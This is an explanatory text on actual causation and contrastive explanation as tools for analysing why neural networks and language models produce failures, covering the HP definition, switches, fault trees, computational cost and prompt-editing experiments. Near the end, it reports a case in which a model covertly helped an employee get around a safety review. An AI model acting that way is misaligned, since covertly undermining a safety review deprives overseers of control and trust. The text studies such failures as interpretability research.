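Adding a variable to a model can change which events count as causes, even when the logic stays the same. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studies the diagrams that safety engineers use to show how component failures combine, through "and" and "or", into the failure of a system. Its example is a Dutch canal lock with an underwater camera. An operator opens the lock when fish are waiting. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the online public and the operator fail to raise the alert. Suppose the electricity and the public fail but the operator does not. Under the 2001 version of the HP definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock staying shut. If we add a variable for "nobody raised the alert", the public's failure is no longer a cause.

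Caltais and colleagues prove that under the modified definition, such additions never change which component failures are causes in a fault tree. Undoing one failure there can't cause another, so holding an intermediate variable at its actual value never helps prevent the outcome. The equation R = C ∧ A ∧ N has this form. The second description of the deletion doesn't, because in it one feature suppresses another. Suppression is common inside neural networks.

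### Switches

The HP definition has trouble with another structure, the switch. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, describe a switch S that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which turns on a light:

- C1 = S
- C2 = ¬S
- Y = C1 ∨ C2

The switch is at 1, so the current takes the first circuit. The light would be on with the switch in either position, and most people would say the switch did not cause it to be on. But if we set S to 0 and hold C2 at its actual value of 0, neither circuit carries current and the light is off. AC2 holds, so the switch is an actual cause.

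Adding variables can create the same fault in other cases. In the earlier example, a prompt's mention of poison triggers a refusal but is not a cause of the harmless answer. Suppose the model also has a variable for a feature that represents a dangerous recipe, and the mention activates that feature too. If we remove the mention but hold the feature at its actual, active value, nothing triggers the refusal and the answer is harmful. The HP definition therefore now counts the mention as a cause of the answer's harmlessness. Lee and Bareinboim work through a network of idealized neurons with this structure and consider the HP verdict a mistake.

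They trace the difficulty to two ideas of causation. One is dependence, meaning that the effect would change if the cause did. The other is production, meaning that influence passes from cause to effect through a chain of intermediate events. In 2018 Beckers and Vennekens proposed a definition on which the alternative to a cause must not also produce the outcome. It rejects the switch, but it rejects Suzy's throw too, because if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit as a result. Beckers later proposed a counterfactual version of the NESS test (2021) and a definition for models with chance in them, in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025). By Lee and Bareinboim's reckoning, both of these accept Suzy's throw and also the switch. Their comparison comes out as follows:

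| Definition | Switch | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP, all three versions | wrong | right | right |
| Beckers and Vennekens | right | wrong | right |
| Beckers's counterfactual NESS test | wrong | right | right |
| *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* | wrong | right | right |
| Lee and Bareinboim | right | right | right |

"Right" here means matching the usual intuitions, and the modified HP definition gets overdetermination right only by counting the events together as a joint cause. A row with every case right is modest evidence for a definition, because its inventors designed it to handle these cases. Beckers has argued that testing definitions against examples can't produce a consensus, since there are too many examples and even more intuitions.

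### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's definition has three conditions for X = x to be a cause:

- Dependence: the outcome changes when one sets X to some alternative value and also sets certain other variables, possibly to values they never had. Those other variables must be ones that would have kept their values if X alone had changed, and no smaller set of changes may be enough to alter the outcome.
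- Production: a path leads from X to the outcome, and every variable along it changes and is itself a cause.
- Asymmetry: if X had taken the alternative value, that value would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

The restriction in the first condition rules out the switch as a cause. Flipping the switch changes both circuits, so we may not hold either of them fixed, and the light stays on.

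Suzy's throw passes the test for being a cause. Billy's throw does not depend on hers, so we can set it to 0. The bottle survives if neither of them throws, but removing only one throw would not have saved it. Her rock hitting the bottle is on the path from her throw to the shattering and is itself a cause. Asymmetry holds because her not throwing could not count as a cause of the shattering if her throwing would also have shattered the bottle. Billy's throw fails the production condition because his rock hits the bottle in neither the actual run nor the imagined one.

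The definition gives these results only if the model includes the right variables. Suppose the model contains only Suzy's throw and the shattering, with Billy's throw taken for granted. The bottle then shatters whether or not Suzy throws, so the equation is BS = ST ∨ ¬ST. The switch example reduces to the same equation when we leave out its circuits. A definition that doesn't count the switch as a cause therefore cannot count Suzy's throw as one in this model. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that distinguishing preemption from switching is "a modeling question, not a definitional one".

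Their result depends on treating Billy's throw as a fixed background condition. If his throw is a variable but the two hits are not, the equation is BS = ST ∨ BT, and their own definition counts both throws as causes. If the hits are also variables, only Suzy's throw counts. Across the three models, Suzy's throw goes from not being a cause to being one of two causes to being the only one, although the events are the same.

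A more detailed outcome can replace the intermediate variables. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server, and Alice's arrives first. If the outcome specifies whose file is on the server, only Alice's request is a cause when the server keeps the first file, only Bob's is when the later file overwrites the earlier one, and both are when the server merges them. If the outcome is just "some file is on the server", all three cases look like overdetermination. The definitions they compare agree in all of these cases, so recording more about the outcome can remove a dispute between definitions.

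### A main head with a backup

In the earlier example, a backup attention head keeps a harmful token ranked above its rival when the main head is inactive. Let M mean that the main head is active, B that the backup head is active, and H that the harmful token ranks above its rival. The equations are B = ¬M and H = M ∨ B.

The main head is a cause under the HP definition but not under Lee and Bareinboim's. Silencing the main head changes the backup, so their definition doesn't let us hold the backup fixed, and the model still outputs the harmful token. They reach the same verdict about a version of the rock-throwing story in which Billy holds back because he sees Suzy throw. A backup that is inactive only because the main component is working has the structure of a switch.

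We can add a variable K for the backup head's capacity to take over, so that B = K ∧ ¬M. K doesn't depend on what the main head does in this run, so we can set it to 0 under Lee and Bareinboim's definition. If the main head is also inactive, the model outputs the rival token because the backup can't take over. The main head is therefore a cause. K is not a cause, because its path to the outcome runs through the backup head, which is inactive in both cases.

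In practice, however, disabling the backup head and holding its output at 0 may be the same experiment, since both can have identical effects on everything downstream. The main head's status as a cause then depends on whether the researcher describes the intervention as removing a capacity or as fixing an activation. This is a reason to be wary of applying the new definition to network components, even if it handles the examples with rocks and lights well.

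She could instead describe the outcome more precisely, as the harmful token's exact score. Silencing the main head lowers that score from 3 to 2, so the main head is a but-for cause of the score being 3. But anything else that shifts the score by even a hundredth of a point is also a but-for cause. Lee and Bareinboim answer that the level of detail depends on the question, and someone who asks why the token won is not asking why it won by exactly that much.

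Experiments have to settle whether the equations are correct. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair comes from opposition already present in the intact network. On the task of predicting which name completes a sentence, all seven heads that fit its account are counterweights, which oppose the main signal and weaken when it disappears. In an invented example, the main head adds 3, a second head always adds 2, and a counterweight subtracts 2 while the main head is active. This network behaves like the backup network when researchers ablate the main head.

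| What researchers ablate | Score if the second head is a backup | Score if there is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Main head | 2 | 2 |
| Second head | 3 | 1 |

The second head is not a cause of the harmful token winning in the backup network. It is a but-for cause in the counterweight network, because without it the token would score 1, below its rival's 1.5. The researchers can tell which network they have only from the last row.

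Real networks seem to contain both mechanisms. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M, a small open model. Researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which retrieve information from earlier in the text, one at a time. The backup response grew and the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero, so a yes-or-no variable for "the backup is active" is a simplification. The backup heads also did not respond when researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to them, so the equation B = K ∧ ¬M probably leaves out something between the retrieval heads and the backup heads.

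Researchers may also fail to notice that they need a backup variable. GPT-2 small has eight documented backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified these eight with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much each head's effect changed after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

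### What makes one choice of variables better?

Halpern and Hitchcock judge a set of variables by whether it leads to false or meaningless predictions about interventions. One of their rules is that the values of different variables should not be logically related. For example, a model should not have one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly, because nobody can intervene to make her say it loudly without saying it.

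This rule can remove a bad result without changing the definition of causation. Suppose an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. With variables for "the train is on the left track" and "the train is on the right track", the modified HP definition counts the switch as a cause of the train's arrival. But a train can't be on both tracks at once, so Halpern and Hitchcock recommend variables for whether each track is blocked. If both tracks are held at their actual state, unblocked, the train arrives whichever way the switch points, so the switch is not a cause. This remedy helps less inside a neural network, where a researcher can set two activations to any combination of values.

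Another standard is proportionality, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992. A cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. For example, the fire's cause is that the match was struck, rather than that it was struck at an angle of 37.2 degrees. Woodward defends an interventionist version, in which the cause's possible values should correspond to the effect's, so that changing the cause's value changes the outcome. Lee and Bareinboim treat proportionality as advice about how to build the model, since the modeller decides which values each variable can take.

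These standards give different results for three things that people might blame for a harmful answer.

"This weight" is easy to set by itself, because a researcher can change one number without changing any other weight, but it does badly on proportionality. If the weight is 0.0213, then 0.0214 and most other nearby values would almost certainly have led to the same answer, so the exact value is too specific. Coarser descriptions of a single weight usually don't separate harmful answers from harmless ones either.

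"This feature" is a better choice of variable if its activation rises and falls with the behaviour. How many values it needs depends on the other variables. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a stuck door that opens only if the owner pushes hard, with an alarm that any push sets off. Two values for the push (hard or not) are enough to explain the door, but explaining the alarm as well takes three (none, soft or hard). Similarly, a feature might need three values if moderate activation leads an agent to mention deletion in its reasoning and high activation leads it to issue the command. Changing one feature without disturbing others can be difficult, because features often share neurons.

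"This disposition" is often the most proportionate description of a recurring failure, since it covers the many arrangements of weights that would produce the same behaviour. But nobody can set a disposition directly, and retraining the network to remove it usually changes other behaviour too, which makes its effect harder to isolate. The disposition also has to be described broadly enough that testers can establish it from other conversations. A tendency to answer a whole class of prompts harmfully meets this requirement, but a disposition to give exactly this answer to exactly this prompt only restates what happened.

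The weights fix the disposition, so a causal model should not treat the two as variables that a researcher could set separately. Asking whether the failure came from the weights or the disposition is like asking whether Martha said "hello" or said it loudly. The feature can be a separate variable, because a researcher can change its activation in one run without changing the weights or the disposition.

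### Are the verdicts arbitrary?

The philosopher Ned Hall has called it "plainly silly" to make causation relative to a causal model. If each party to a dispute can pick its own variables, the developer can choose a causal model in which the user's request was a cause, and the user can choose one in which it was not.

The usual reply is that a model can be wrong about what an intervention would do. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. A model with a single variable for the fire, with the values "none", "May" and "June", implies that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of June. Using a separate variable for each month removes the error. An engineer would make the same mistake by using one variable for "the agent's plan mentions deletion" throughout a long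 run, because an early mention may lead to a command while a later one may only report it. Causal abstraction is a separate test that checks whether interventions on a simple model have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the full network.

That reply works against false models, but both models in the dispute over the user's request correctly predict the results of their own interventions. The better argument for the internal model is that it also correctly predicts the results of interventions that the text-level model can't represent, and that it contains the variables needed to separate the two orders. When two accurate models conflict in this way, the more detailed one has the stronger claim.

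But Halpern proved in 2016 that adding variables can make HP verdicts alternate endlessly between "cause" and "not a cause", unless the model also ranks how normal different situations are. Lee and Bareinboim show that their definition stops the alternation in Halpern's example, though they leave open whether its verdicts always survive added detail. They trace the alternation to a clause in the earlier HP versions that the modified version lacks. Under the modified version, an event that is a cause by itself remains one as long as the new variables don't change the results of the old interventions, because the old contingency is still available. But added variables can still turn a non-cause into a cause, as happened with the mention of poison, or remove an event from a joint cause, as happened with the user's request.

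But-for causes are the least sensitive to the choice of variables, since they need no contingency. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives a similar example, using a system that makes predictions from pictures of people. The total influence of a person's youth on the prediction is the same whether or not the causal model includes grey hair and glasses, but the share that counts as direct ranges from all of it to none. In the case of the deleted records, the permission and the missing filter remain causes whatever researchers discover about the agent's features. The company can establish that both are causes before anyone looks inside the network, but it can't yet do so for the user's request.

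## Can actual causes be computed for a neural network?

Once someone has chosen the variables and written down the equations, computing the actual causes of an outcome is mechanical but can take an enormous number of tests. In a test under the HP definition, the tester changes each variable as part of the candidate cause, holds it at its actual value as part of the contingency, or lets it follow its equation. With n variables, there are 3ⁿ ways to assign these three roles. In 2ⁿ of them the tester changes nothing, which leaves 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ tests.

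The model of Suzy and Billy has four variables besides the shattering, so a complete search takes 65 tests. With 28 variables it takes about 2.3 × 10¹³, and with 100 it takes about 5 × 10⁴⁷, even if each variable has only two possible values. Searching only for single but-for causes takes one test per variable, because it leaves out contingencies and joint causes, which account for nearly all the tests in a complete search.

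### How hard the problem is in general

A clever method can skip many of these tests, but probably not in every case. Halpern proved that under the modified definition, deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed answer can be checked quickly, even if finding one takes a long time. Here the proposed answer is a contingency and an alternative value, which can be checked with one run of the model. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known method solves such problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

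The proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true or false to its statements. Halpern builds a causal model in which X₀ passes its value to X₁, …, Xₙ, one variable for each statement in the formula. The outcome Y is 1 if X₀ is 1 and the formula is true. In the actual case every variable is 0. To test whether X₀ = 0 caused Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1, which makes every statement true except those we hold at 0. Choosing a contingency therefore means choosing which statements are true, and X₀ = 0 is a cause exactly when some choice makes the formula true. Neural networks can compute logical formulas, so the worst case is no easier for them.

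Checking a joint cause means testing AC3 (minimality) as well as AC2. A single run in which the outcome disappears is enough to establish AC2, but AC3 requires showing that changing only part of the candidate cause never prevents the outcome, whatever else is held fixed. Halpern proved that the general problem is D1P-complete, where D1P is the class of problems that combine a task like AC2 with a task like AC3.

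*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) showed that causes are even harder to compute under the 2005 version of the definition. One of its conditions has to hold for every subset of certain variables, so even checking a proposed contingency can take a long search.

These results are about the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) translates the modified definition into logical formulas for SAT solvers, programs refined over decades to solve such formulas. The solvers could check a candidate cause in under five seconds in models with more than 4,000 variables, whereas earlier search methods were limited to models with fewer than 30. But the user has to supply the candidate, and the models consist of yes-or-no variables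 with logical equations and contain no neural network.

### A loan application

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) search for all the actual causes of a network's prediction. They combine a causal model of the input features with the trained network, which takes those features and produces a score.

In their main example, a bank's network estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan, and the bank classes any score of 0.5 or more as high risk. The network receives five yes-or-no features: high income (INC), high expenses (EXP), negative cashflow (NEG), unsecured exposure (UNS) and a guarantor (GUA). Three of them depend on others:

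- EXP = INC ⊕ U₁
- NEG = (EXP ∧ ¬INC) ⊕ U₂
- UNS = (NEG ∧ ¬GUA) ⊕ U₃

The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two". Each U is an exogenous variable that allows for exceptions by reversing the rule when it equals 1. This applicant has a high income, no guarantor, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = U₃ = 1.

| Test | INC | EXP | NEG | UNS | GUA | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
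| EXP set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| NEG set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 or more |
| NEG set to 0, UNS held at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0.5 |

High expenses are a but-for cause of the high-risk verdict. Negative cashflow is also an actual cause, but only with unsecured exposure as the contingency. No other feature is a cause, and there are no joint causes.

The third row is odd, because removing the applicant's negative cashflow gives her an unsecured exposure. Someone with negative cashflow and no guarantor would normally have an unsecured exposure already, but she doesn't, so U₃ must be 1. The ⊕ then reverses the rule for every other level of cashflow too. If the exception only cancelled the exposure, so that UNS = NEG ∧ ¬GUA ∧ ¬U₃, removing the negative cashflow would leave UNS at 0, and negative cashflow would be a but-for cause. Both equations fit everything the bank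 knows about this applicant. Strobel and colleagues assume that the causal model is given and correct, and the result for negative cashflow depends on that assumption.

### Testing many cases at once

Their algorithm tests many contingencies at once by leaving some features undecided and calculating a range that must contain the network's score for every way of setting them. If the whole range lies at 0.5 or above, none of those settings changes the verdict, and the algorithm discards them all. If the whole range lies below 0.5, the candidate satisfies AC2. If the range includes scores on both sides, the algorithm tries both values of one undecided feature and calculates a new range for each.

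The first range for the guarantor runs from 0.35 to 0.83, which is inconclusive because it includes 0.5. Splitting the cases by whether unsecured exposure is held at its actual value gives two ranges that are both above 0.5, so the missing guarantor is not a cause. The first range for high income runs from 0.08 to 1.00, and the algorithm needs two rounds of splitting to reject high income as a cause.

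The ranges are easy to calculate because each layer of the network only multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. Upper and lower limits on a layer's inputs therefore give limits on its outputs. These limits may be too wide but never too narrow, so a range that lies entirely on one side can be trusted. The algorithm tries small candidate sets first and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, so the causes it reports satisfy AC3. Strobel and colleagues prove that it finds every actual cause, along with a contingency of the smallest possible size. In the worst case it takes about twice as many steps as testing every case, so it saves time only when it can settle large groups of cases early.

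Actual causes can often be computed. On randomly generated causal models with 20 variables, the algorithm took a median of 5.8 seconds, against 92 seconds for exhaustive search. With 28 variables, which give 2.3 × 10¹³ pairs of candidate cause and contingency, it took 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs with 30 variables hit the 180-second limit, as did all the runs with 34. The size of the network affected the time much less. With ten variables, going from 96 artificial neurons to 8,160 raised the median from 3.9 seconds to 4.4. An older exact method, which turns the network into a set of constraints, finished no runs with ten or more variables on a network of 480 neurons.

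Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7 percent had more than one minimal cause, and nearly 30 percent had at least 15. Another 13 percent had exactly one, and the rest had none because no permitted change moved the score far enough. Only 52 of the 10,885 causes in these runs were single variables, so testing one variable at a time would have missed almost all of them. Random models may exaggerate how rare single-variable causes are, since about a third of the causes in the case study below were single features, but in either case a prediction is likely to have more than one cause.

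### Food assistance

The case study concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. Officials re-investigate a small sample of households to find out how often the original decision on benefits was wrong. Strobel and colleagues trained a network to predict which cases contain errors, using 20 yes-or-no features. They took the causal model from federal regulations, under which ten of the features follow from the other ten. For example, a household passes the gross income test if its income is low enough or if it has an elderly or disabled member.

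The households that the network flagged for review had 11 distinct profiles. The algorithm found a median of 23 causes per profile. When the researchers treated all 20 features as independent, the median rose to 50. Of the 1,118 causes it then found, 14.9 percent were spurious, meaning that the change no longer removed the flag once the researchers recalculated the dependent features.

The test used to label sets spurious requires more of a cause than the HP definition does. It recalculates every dependent feature, which amounts to a but-for test. The HP definition also allows all the other features to be held at their actual values, which gives the network the same input as in the independent version. Each of the 167 spurious sets therefore passes AC2 in the full model too, and either is an actual cause or contains one. Negative cashflow counts as a cause in the loan example for the same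 reason. The figure is better evidence about the HP definition than about the independent method, because it shows how readily the definition allows combinations that the regulations rule out, such as a household that has an elderly member but is recorded as having no elderly or disabled member.

Modeling the dependencies between features also reveals smaller causes, because changing one feature can change others. On the random models, the version that treats features as independent found only a third of the true minimal causes, and most of the causes it reported were larger than necessary.

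Strobel and colleagues warn that the 14.9 percent applies only to this causal model and this network. Their causal model leaves out deductions and state waivers, and the network was right in 62.8 percent of cases, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right in 60.3 percent. The causes explain why the network flagged a household, not why the household's benefits might be wrong. A cause may also be a derived feature such as "eligible", which a caseworker can't change directly.

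### Images, where pixels are treated as independent

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2025) look for several actual causes of a single output from an image classifier, a network that names what a picture shows. According to Strobel and colleagues, Chockler and colleagues query the classifier repeatedly, without access to its weights, and assume that the features are independent.

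That assumption makes the search much smaller. If no pixel depends on another, a pixel left alone keeps its actual value anyway, so there is no need to search over contingencies, and the number of cases falls from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. But even a small 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, too many for any program to check every set, so a practical method has to approximate. Independence is also only roughly true of pictures, since changing the pixels of a dog's ear and leaving the rest of the dog alone may produce a picture that no camera would take.

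### Controllers and physical events

Causal models are easier to come by when a network controls a machine, because physics supplies most of the equations. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, look for the earliest bad decision that led to a failure. One of their cases is Mountain Car, a simulated car in a valley that has to reach a flag on a hill. At each step a neural network accelerates left (−1), accelerates right (1) or does nothing (0), and the equations are:

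- position(t + 1) = position(t) + velocity(t)
- velocity(t + 1) = velocity(t) + 0.001 × action(t) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position(t))

At position 0, accelerating right changes the velocity by 0.001 − 0.0025 = −0.0015, so the car slows down even at full power. A sensible-looking decision can therefore contribute to a failure many steps later, and the number of possible decision sequences is huge.

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour use an earlier version of the HP definition, which also requires the cause to be sufficient for the outcome under certain conditions. They first search a small selection of the system's possible runs for the failure and for an alternative run that avoids it. If both are in the selection, they exist in the full system too. To check sufficiency, they use a simplified system that allows every real run and some impossible ones, so anything that holds for all of its runs also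 holds for the real ones. If either step fails, they refine the simplified system and try again. Any cause the method finds is genuine, but it can miss causes. They report that the method was several orders of magnitude faster than solving the same problems without simplification. They tested it on Mountain Car, a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot whose controller is not a neural network.

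The method identifies a decision, such as "accelerated right at step 12", as the cause. Its model does not include the network's weights and activations, so the method can't explain why the network made that decision.

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) deals with a different problem, that the usual definitions produce too many causes. Suppose a robot at position 49 pushes a block from 50 to 52, and an obstacle stands behind the robot at position 20. The obstacle's position counts as an actual cause of the block's movement, because an obstacle right in front of the block would have stopped it. The same is true of every other object in the room, however far away. The same problem arises in a language model when a single weight can take extreme values.

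They divide all possible situations into regions where the outcome depends on only some of the variables. In the region that contains the actual situation, only the robot's position matters, so the obstacle is not a functional actual cause. Among the divisions that fit, the definition uses the one that keeps the number of relevant variables lowest across all situations. Whether something counts as a cause of one event therefore depends partly on how the division treats situations that never occurred.

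Chuck and colleagues also learn the regions from recorded observations, so they don't need the equations. They train one network to choose which variables to keep in each situation and another to predict the outcome from those variables alone, with a penalty for each variable kept. In a simulated pushing task, this method misidentified causes 13 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the best alternative. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the figures were 3.6 and 10 percent. The researchers took the correct answers from the simulator's record of which objects had interacted, so these scores measure how well the method detects interactions. The method finds causes of events around a network, such as a block moving, rather than causes of the network's own output.

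### Sampling instead of searching

Urbaniak, Witty and Waxman (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, score candidate explanations instead of giving yes-or-no verdicts. Their method, Probabilistic Causal Impact, starts with a causal model that includes probabilities. The user chooses a distribution over candidate explanations, another over alternative values for each variable, and a scoring rule. The method then samples cases at random to estimate a score for each candidate. It builds on the HP definition and on Pearl's probabilities of necessity (how likely the outcome would have been absent without a factor) and sufficiency (how likely the factor would have produced the outcome). Urbaniak and colleagues show that both actual causation and Pearl's probabilities are special cases of their framework, and they have applied it to a deployed causal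 model trained on millions of data points.

Sampling scales well because the accuracy of an average depends on the number of samples, not the number of possible cases. With 10,000 independent samples, the standard error of an estimated proportion is at most half a percentage point, whether there are 20 variables or 20,000. But if an event is an actual cause because of one contingency in a billion, that many random draws will almost certainly miss the contingency. Such a cause arguably deserves a low score anyway. The scores also depend on the distributions the user chose, so two investigators with the same causal model could rank the same candidates differently.

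### Fault trees

Fault trees avoid most of these difficulties because engineers build the causal model from what they know about the system, and the model has a simple form. Caltais and colleagues proved that holding intermediate variables fixed never helps to find a cause in a fault tree, so the search can ignore contingencies. An actual cause is then a minimal set of failed components whose repair would have prevented the system's failure.

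Suppose that the electricity, the public and the operator all fail at the canal lock. Correcting the electricity alone doesn't help, and neither does correcting both of the other two. There are two joint causes: the electricity with the public, and the electricity with the operator. Larger fault trees can still have very many sets to check, but each check is quick and the components are known.

Engineers can often describe the software around a language model in this way. In the case of the deleted records, the tree would include the delete command, the permission and the missing filter, but it would show the network that issued the command as a single component.

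### Why language models are harder

A search over 10,000 components would involve about 10⁴⁷⁷¹ combinations of cause and contingency. Experiments by Strobel and colleagues suggest that the number of variables in the causal model matters most, so one might describe a language model with only 20 variables. Exhaustive search would still take about 3.5 billion runs, or 110 years at one second per run. Testing whole groups of cases at once might shorten this, but nobody has shown that it works on networks close to the size of a language model. The calculated ranges also tend to widen with every layer until they are too wide to be useful.

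A partial search is feasible. With 20 variables, a researcher can apply the but-for test to every variable and every pair in 210 runs. If changing one variable prevents the harmful answer, with or without a contingency, she has shown that it is a cause. To show that a variable is not a cause, she would have to try all 524,288 contingencies, which would take six days at one second per run, and repeat this for every alternative value. Reports that a component played no part in a failure therefore deserve more suspicion than reports that it did.

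Even an instant search would not show what the variables mean. The results are useful because the bank named its five features and the regulations defined the 20 variables in the SNAP study. Someone describing a language model with 20 variables has to decide which activations belong to each one, with no equivalent of the regulations to consult.

The parts of a prompt also depend on one another, and nobody has equations that describe how. If the user had asked the agent to archive the customer records instead of clearing the folder, she might also have named a destination, mentioned a deadline or attached a different file. Researchers usually change one part of a prompt and leave the rest alone, which treats the parts as independent. The edited prompt may be one that nobody would have written, and the model's response may be weak evidence of what would have happened if the user had wanted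 something else.

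## Why did the model say this rather than something else?

An engineer who edits a prompt has to know what change in the answer to look for. Suppose an assistant tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a drug. "Why did it say that?" could mean why it answered instead of refusing, why it gave a wrong figure instead of the right one, or why it left out a warning. Philosophers call the alternative in such a question the foil, and the answer to the question a contrastive explanation.

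In Khalifa's example, explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry requires citing a difference between the two students, perhaps that she studied and he didn't. But if she studied equally hard for chemistry and biology, her studying doesn't explain why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology, and we need to cite a difference between the two subjects instead.

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a rule called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. Jane's studying meets the condition only if John did not also study.

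"Counterpart" is clear enough with two students, but it is harder to apply to a single conversation, where P and Q exclude each other. The computer scientist Tim Miller restated the condition for structural causal models. Roughly, a contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variable or variables, the actual value x and an alternative x′. The actual value must be at least part of an actual cause of P, and the alternative must be at least part of a cause of Q in some situation that interventions could bring about. The two values must also differ, which removes everything that P and Q would have had in common.

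### A dangerous dose

Let N = 1 if the user says she is a nurse, K = 1 if the model's weights favour the correct dose, and B = 1 if the system prompt bans disclaimers. The assistant refuses if N = 0. If N = 1, it states a dose, which is correct if K = 1 and ten times too high if K = 0. It adds a warning to the dose unless B = 1. In the actual conversation, N = 1, K = 0 and B = 1.

| Intervention | Answer |
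|---|---|
| None | wrong dose, no warning |
| N set to 0 | refusal |
| K set to 1 | correct dose, no warning |
| B set to 0 | wrong dose with a warning |

All three variables are but-for causes of the outcome "wrong dose, no warning", but which of them explain it depends on the foil. The assistant answered rather than refused because the user said she was a nurse. It gave the wrong dose rather than the correct one because of missing or false knowledge in the weights (K). It left out the warning because of the system prompt (B). For someone who thinks the assistant should have given the correct dose with a warning, the contrastive cause is K and B together, because no single change would produce that foil.

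"P rather than Q" means more than "P and not Q", though some philosophers have treated the two as equivalent. In the example, lifting the ban on disclaimers would have changed the answer, so the ban is a cause of "wrong dose, no warning, and no refusal". But the ban has nothing to do with why the assistant answered rather than refused.

A foil can still leave many candidate causes, especially when the cause is something missing. In an example from *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, some milk goes off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have been fine if the Queen had put it back, yet nobody accepts her failure to do so as an explanation. Likewise, the assistant would probably have given the correct dose if the company had connected it to a drug database, or if the user had pasted in the leaflet from the packet. Both absences fit the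 same foil, and choosing between them depends partly on who was supposed to do what.

### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

Each contrastive explanation predicts the result of an edit. If the user's claim to be a nurse disabled the refusal, deleting the claim should bring the refusal back. If a ban in the system prompt suppressed the warning, deleting the ban should restore the warning. An explanation based on missing or false knowledge is harder to test, because editing the prompt doesn't change the weights. If the engineer adds the correct dose to the prompt and the assistant then repeats it, the error depended on the dose being absent from the prompt. But that doesn't show whether the weights favoured a wrong figure or no particular figure.

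In 2022 Yin and Neubig used a contrastive method to measure which words in a prompt raised the score of a language model's chosen token relative to an alternative, or foil, token. CELL, a contrastive method from 2024 that needs no access to the model's weights, searches for small prompt edits that produce a contrasting response, such as one that contradicts the original.

Both methods started from a response that somebody had already picked out. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search for puzzling behaviour as well. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

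1. It collects 30 responses from the model under study to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. A second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses each time, and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes.
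4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the system drops the weakly supported ones.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short function, randomNum(max, min), which adds "min" to a random whole number below "max". The model claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The model apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

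In another case, a model covertly helped an employee get around a safety review. The agent traced this to a line in the system prompt that few engineers would have suspected, which told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

Five evaluation runs on three models produced 5,030 investigations, at about two dollars each, and 15,893 claims that an edit does or doesn't change a particular behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim of change as true if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved it by at most 15. Filtering out vague mechanisms, confounded edits and results that did not reproduce left 5,643 claims. They treat only the measured effects of the edits as established, because many of the written explanations are probably wrong in part or miss an important factor.

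They then used the claims to test three tools that translate a model's activations into descriptions or labelled features. A separate AI agent had to predict whether an edit would change Gemma's behaviour. Reading only the conversation, it scored 0.814, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With each tool, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. The tools' output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For one tool, a judge found the causal link stated explicitly in 3 of 479 cases where it existed.

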